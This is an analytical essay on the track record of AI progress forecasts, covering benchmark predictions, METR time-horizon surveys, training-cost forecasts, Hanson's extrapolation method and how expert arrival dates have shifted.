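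Forecast errors were less one-sided on an older set of questions than in the contests on MATH and MMLU. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions about AI that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of such questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

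### How often forecasts were too low, and why

Steinhardt's two rounds on Hypermind, the persuasion tournament and the AI Digest survey contain 15 resolved benchmark forecasts, counting the Olympiad question. If a miss of up to 5 points counts as accurate, ten were too low, four were accurate and one was too high. RE-Bench, with a miss of 0.03, counts as accurate, and the tournament's four questions count as too low because both groups gave the outcome less than an even chance. If Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 replace Hypermind's, eight were too low, six were accurate and one was too high.

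Forecasts have therefore been too low more often than too high, but the 15 forecasts are not all independent. Six of them concern two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. GPT-4 set the MMLU record for 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record for the same date.

Linear extrapolation explains few of these misses. Only the 2022 MMLU forecast could count as a linear extrapolation, and only with a generous choice of line. Hypermind's 2023 MMLU forecast was well below the linear trend. For MATH in 2022, forecasters had no trend to extend, but they still predicted accelerating progress.

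New methods explain more of the forecast error. Minerva worked through problems step by step, had extra training on mathematical texts, and took a majority vote over many attempts. The vote alone raised its score by almost 17 points. No extrapolation of earlier MATH scores could have predicted that combination of methods. Reasoning models later had a similar effect on FrontierMath. Forecasters can allow for such jumps by giving high scores more probability, even when they can't say what will cause the jumps. After the first contest, a commenter suggested, admittedly in hindsight, that forecasters should have given a score of 80% on MATH within a year more than a 5% chance, because so few people had yet tried to improve on the early results.

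Outdated starting points also contributed to errors in the tournament's first-stage MATH forecasts and on the revenue question, and probably in Hypermind's MMLU forecast. In the AI Digest survey, some people still reasoned from 55% on SWE-bench Verified after o3 had reached 71.7%, because the organisers took several weeks to update the figure. The overall forecast was still too high, so starting from an outdated score doesn't always make a forecast too low.

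Forecasters may have predicted low scores on MMLU because the top score had already passed 67% and they were cautious about forecasting scores near the maximum. This is not a plausible reason for the low forecasts on MATH in 2021, when the top score was 6.9%. Some AI Digest respondents, however, ignored the maximum on RE-Bench and predicted a score above 1.82, which is roughly the highest the tasks allow.

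The choice of benchmarks may also skew the count. Researchers tend to ask about tests that AI still does badly on, and a best-ever score can't fall. If the best score on a test is 7%, a forecast of 13% can be too high by at most 6 points but too low by up to 87. This asymmetry makes the average size of the misses a poor measure of bias, but it doesn't explain why a median forecast would be repeatedly too low. The contest's test with altered images, where progress was slower than predicted, attracted much less attention afterwards.

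### Ranges that are too narrow

Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each given as a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Before the outcomes were known, Carlini (2025) showed in *AI forecasting retrospective* that many of these ranges were too narrow.

One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers' ranges overlapped so little that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If, hypothetically, 50 readers said 50–80% and another 50 said 85–99%, a result of 70% or 90% would make half of them wrong, and 82% would make all of them wrong. Carlini found the same pattern on every question, so bad luck on a single question can't explain it.

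Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who expected it to remain useless. Teaching them about compound growth would raise their forecast ranges but not widen them.

The AI Digest respondents did better. Their 80% ranges contained the outcome 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 ranges contained the outcome, very close to the intended 80%. On revenue, 58% did. But giving a range was optional, and well under half of those who answered each benchmark question gave a valid one, so those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

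In Steinhardt's first contest, the effects of low central forecasts and narrow ranges are hard to separate. On some questions, Hypermind's software limited the width of the ranges people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought a wider limit might well have brought the MMLU result inside his range. It wouldn't have helped with MATH, where he hadn't reached the limit. He would probably have given high MATH scores more weight if the software had allowed a less regular distribution, but he still thought it very likely that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile.

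## Forecasts of time horizons, computing inputs and arrival dates

Time horizons, training budgets and the number of years until some future kind of AI have no ceiling at 100%, unlike benchmark scores. A low forecast for a benchmark score may be sensible because the score is close to its maximum. If forecasters have exponential growth bias, it should be easier to see in forecasts of quantities without that limit.

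### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18, doublings. The survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. Recent estimates from METR's data are closer to four months, which would give a horizon of about 6 hours at the end of the year. METR calculated the doubling times in its January update for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. The results for each of those doubling times are as follows.

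| Trend starts in | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median is close to the slowest of these. Someone who remembered METR's original finding, a doubling every seven months, and compounded that old growth rate correctly would have answered 3.4 hours.

A straight-line extrapolation gives almost the same answer. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon reached 90 minutes 147 days later, a rise of about 13 minutes a month. Continuing at that rate until the end of 2026 gives 3.3 hours.

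The straight-line extrapolation also depends on its starting point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 80% time horizons of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5.

| Earlier point | Adding the same amount | Multiplying by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.3 hours | 12 hours |

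All three starting points come from the older tasks, but the 1.5 hours comes from the newer ones, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the same adjustment applies to Opus 4.5, its 27 minutes become 42, and the last straight line reaches only 2.9 hours. The experts' forecast was therefore a little above every linear continuation and below every exponential one. They could have been thinking linearly or assuming exponential growth with a doubling time of seven months, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

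The forecast soon looked too low. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and about 20 minutes below the experts', more than seven months before the forecast date. Naam wrote in November that the same system reached 4 hours on METR's 80% chart, which would put it above all three medians.

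Later systems are probably well ahead of that, but the evidence is indirect. Naam compared index-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's own records, and those estimates work out at about 9 and 6 hours. They were converted from another scale rather than measured directly, but they suggest that a doubling time of four months was a better guide than seven for METR's tasks, which the survey question was about. The final answer may also depend on the choice of tasks, since Kinniment and colleagues changed the test in November.

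### Eight-hour tasks

In the same survey, the institute also asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

Each group's forecast for the end of 2026 can be extended either by adding the same number of hours per month or by keeping the same doubling time.

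| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Straight line reaches 8 hours | Same doubling time reaches 8 hours | Median date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date fits a straight line through their own numbers. The other two groups gave later dates than a straight line through theirs would predict, the public by about eight years. Linear extrapolation would have brought these two groups' forecasts closer to the exponential, so it can't fully explain why their dates were so late.

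Many respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Others may have answered the two questions separately, choosing a reasonable-sounding number for this year and a reasonable-sounding date for a hard task. The phrase "eight hours or more" might also have made some people think of much longer tasks. The medians can't show which explanation is right, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. Comparing each respondent's two answers would help.

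### Forecasters who used an exponential

Some forecasts of time horizons were explicitly exponential and still too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes one she made on 14 January. The best 50% horizon then was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, and gave an 80% chance of a result above about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

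By 5 March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. The forecast still had ten months to run, and the estimate was very uncertain, but the best system's time horizon had already gone through more than half of the doublings expected for the year. If the forecast was wrong, the error was in the doubling time she used, not in her arithmetic.

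Traders in a play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, made a similar mistake. When the market's description was written, GPT-5 held the record at 2 hours 17 minutes. A linear extrapolation from o3 and GPT-5 would have given just under 5 hours by the end of August 2026. In December 2025 traders gave only a 16% chance to anything below 6 hours, so few of them can have been extrapolating linearly. Their prices imply a median of about 9 hours, or a doubling time of between six and seven months. They put the chance of 16 hours or more at about 15%, and METR later placed Mythos Preview in that range. METR's switch to new tasks explains part of the difference.

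Forecasts from 2025 were instead too high. According to a reply to tdo, the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year, about eight times the actual figure of roughly half an hour. But Mythos Preview got close to 4 hours only a few months later. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

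Within twelve months, people who knew that the series was exponential made large errors in both directions. Small differences in the assumed doubling time change forecasts considerably. Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3, and one of four months multiplies it by 8.

### Spending on training runs

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast how much money would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar calculated the yearly growth these forecasts imply and compared it with the range in a 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI. The low end of each tournament range is the growth between the group's median 5th-percentile forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the high end is the growth between the median 95th-percentile forecasts for those years.

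| | Growth in spending per year | Total growth, 2024 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4–11% | 5- to 15-fold |
| Experts | 5.7–19.5% | 4- to 103-fold |
| Epoch AI | 34–91.4% | 2,000-fold to 21 million-fold |

The comparison is unfair, even though the gap looks like a textbook case of exponential growth bias, because growth of 91% a year has to stop long before 2050. Epoch AI put spending in 2023 at $60 million, and multiplying that by the 21 million in the last column gives more than ten times the world's yearly output. Epoch AI based its range on past trends and did not present the model's results as its staff's considered view.

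An average over 26 years also doesn't show what forecasters expected in the near term. A forecaster who expected spending to double every year until 2028 and then grow by 3% a year would report average growth of 14%, well inside the experts' range.

In their written explanations, several teams said they had considered an exponential trend and rejected it. One noted that on the earlier trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The same team pointed out that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. Another team thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

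Others expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to hold costs down, or thought that companies would run short of text to train on. Meta and Google were cutting back at the time, and one suggested explanation for the recent spending was that researchers had been showing off. Those who forecast higher spending cited rivalry between rich companies, competition between the United States and China, and the potential profits from AI.

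Some of these reasons to expect slower growth were good, but later figures suggest that the forecasts for 2024 were too low. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the forecasts closed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the training cost more than $100 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, cost $191 million. Estimates vary widely depending on how costs are counted, and some for GPT-4 are below the experts' median.

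Participants therefore probably started from the wrong level. The team that saw costs stuck at $10 million couldn't have known about GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. One explanation included a prediction that a shortage of data would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took more than 30 times as much computing as training Chinchilla.

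So far, growth has also been faster than the tournament's ranges. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, faster than the top of the organisation's earlier range. The estimate mostly covers years before the forecast period and can't show whether an average to 2050 is too low.

### Progress in algorithms and a threefold speed-up

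A related question in the tournament asked how much less computing a program would need to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 the improvement was 44-fold, a doubling about every 16 months. One team extended this exponential trend and calculated improvements of 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030.

Others doubted that such a rate could last and thought it would fall back towards the average. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' range was 23% to 58% a year and the experts' was 41% to 70%. The 44-fold trend is about 72% a year, so both groups in effect treated the past trend as the most optimistic case. Epoch AI's model used 62% to about 350%, partly because it drew on newer research that included language models.

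A forecaster can also expect exponential growth to continue but doubt that it will speed up. In a small pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. They were asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

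The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When both groups were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that level, not about what would follow. With so few participants, either median could shift if one or two people changed their minds.

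METR's later study of Anthropic comes closest to showing the outcome. Infobae reports that METR put the company's pace of improvement in October 2026 at nearly double the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't resolve the question, but it does make a threefold speed-up seem more likely than 8%.

### Hanson's method for arrival dates

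The economist Robin Hanson's method is the clearest use of linear extrapolation in AI forecasting. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance over the past 20 years, then divided 20 by that share. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, which gives 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, put the result from Hanson's informal survey at 372 years.

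The same method gives very different results with other people's answers. AI Impacts applied it to a larger survey of AI researchers from 2016 and got 36 years. Using only the answers of those who had worked in their subfield for at least 20 years, it got 142 years. When asked directly for the date by which there was an even chance of machines being able to do every task, the survey's respondents gave a median answer of 2061, close to the date implied by the 36-year estimate.

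Mark Xu, who wrote up a series of interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected that the method ignores the growth in computing that made the progress possible. The computing available for AI research had grown about a thousandfold in the 20 years that Hanson's acquaintances were judging. Assuming that progress will continue at the same pace therefore requires assuming that computing will keep growing at the same pace.

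Xu and Shulman calculated how much computing the largest training run would use after 372 years. If the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, spending on that run rises by a factor of about 10⁵. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much. Together, these increases multiply the computing used by 10⁵³, giving 10⁷⁶ operations if GPT-3 used 10²³. They consider this absurd because it is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence. Even the 142-year result implies 10⁴³ operations, which they call more arguable but still extremely high.

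They also give an example with savings. One dollar that grows by 10% a year reaches $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion after about 241. A saver aiming for $10 billion who used Hanson's method at $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, would multiply the elapsed time by ten and expect to wait 2,174 years in all, when the goal is only 24 years away. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the savings avoids the error. On that scale the saver is a tenth of the way at $10, which takes 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right total.

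The researchers' percentages may work like the dollars in this example. Xu and Shulman note that people would probably rate an AI as clever as a chimpanzee at much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans. If ratings rise mostly near the end, a small percentage today is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. Many respondents seem to have noticed something like this, since 67% of those in the 2016 survey and 44% in Hanson's said progress was accelerating.

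One reply is that computing may not be the bottleneck. If researchers lack the right ideas, even unlimited computing wouldn't produce human-level AI, and the amount available in 372 years is irrelevant. Time and the number of researchers would matter more, and a straight-line extrapolation might then be reasonable. Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has suggested that better hardware allows researchers to find better algorithms. Some of his writing implies that he accepts the enormous computing requirement.

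As Xu and Shulman acknowledge, the calculation also exceeds physical limits. Computing can't grow 10⁵³-fold, so its growth has to slow at some point, and progress that depends on it might slow too. Their argument is strong against 372 years as a business-as-usual forecast, but much weaker against the 36-year result, which by the same calculation would require only about 160,000 times more computing. The argument also doesn't predict an arrival date.

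### How the dated milestones turned out

Researchers in the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with events up to 2023. He counted six milestones that the experts had placed too early and six too late, so the errors had no consistent direction. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

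Another analysis of the 2016 answers reached a similar conclusion using the Brier score, where lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have given 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29, both worse than answering 50% throughout.

In 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group, and this time Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than forecast and none that came later. This is weaker evidence that the forecasts were too cautious than it seems, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and he was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late.

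The details are harder to excuse, since eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. In Alexander's view, ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey, though the median forecasts for them had been between four and ten years. Like many of Meikle's participants, respondents were also wrong about the present, and gave future dates for some things AI had already done. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though one had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

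Some of the most distant dates forecast in 2016 have turned out to be far too late. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, and researchers in 2022 expected it in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its systems had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, above the best human score of 90. If that result counts as matching the best competitors, the 2016 forecast was 26 years too late and the 2022 forecast about two.

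### Dates that move earlier or later

Alexander suspects that many researchers don't calculate an arrival date, but choose a number of years that sounds right. Under what he calls Platt's Law, transformative AI is always about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone date moved three years later, half the shift that would have occurred if researchers had kept the milestones the same number of years away.

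A forecast date that stays the same number of years away isn't always a mistake. If a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening every year, about 2.3%, and learns nothing new, the date by which it has an even chance of having happened is always 30 years off. That date moves one year later each year that the event doesn't happen. The forecaster is wrong only if they keep the distance fixed despite relevant news, and there was plenty between 2016 and 2022.

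Forecast dates for human-level AI have sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Their overall forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey, even though the 2019 definition was somewhat easier to meet. Among the 49 people whose answers the team could match across both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

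Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates for several narrower milestones than those surveyed in 2016. The date by which they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. They had apparently noticed the progress of language models without concluding that machines would do everything sooner. By 2023 researchers did expect that sooner. Grace and colleagues found a date of 2047 that year, 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before.

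Forecasters on Metaculus have changed their minds more abruptly. Alexander describes a question about when a fairly undemanding form of general AI would arrive. The forecast date moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, then gradually moved back out by about 15 years for no clear reason. It became earlier again in April 2022, after results from Google's language model PaLM confirmed many researchers' belief that larger models would keep getting better.

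Such swings are a sign of error whichever date proves right. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it today, so the direction of the next change in a good forecast should be unpredictable. If dates only moved earlier, that would be good evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting slow progress. The record up to 2022 is mixed, but dates have mostly moved earlier since then.

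The LEAP panel is still cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of their labour. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 moves the date by which the experts expect a 50% chance of agreement from 2050 to roughly 2057.

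Over the previous nine months, experts had slightly raised their forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the average among those who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answer by a point or less, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The tournament's and the panel's dates depend on more than how fast people expect computing to grow. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithms into Epoch AI's model. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070 of an AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Asked directly, the same group gave 3.75%. For experts, the model gave 65% and the direct answer was 16%. The model's probabilities were far higher than the forecasters' own, even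 with the slow growth in inputs they predicted, so they must have doubted that more computing leads to such rapid economic growth. Correcting their forecasts of input growth would not remove that doubt.

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks this was the right direction but that people should have moved months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance that AI fully automates its own research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.
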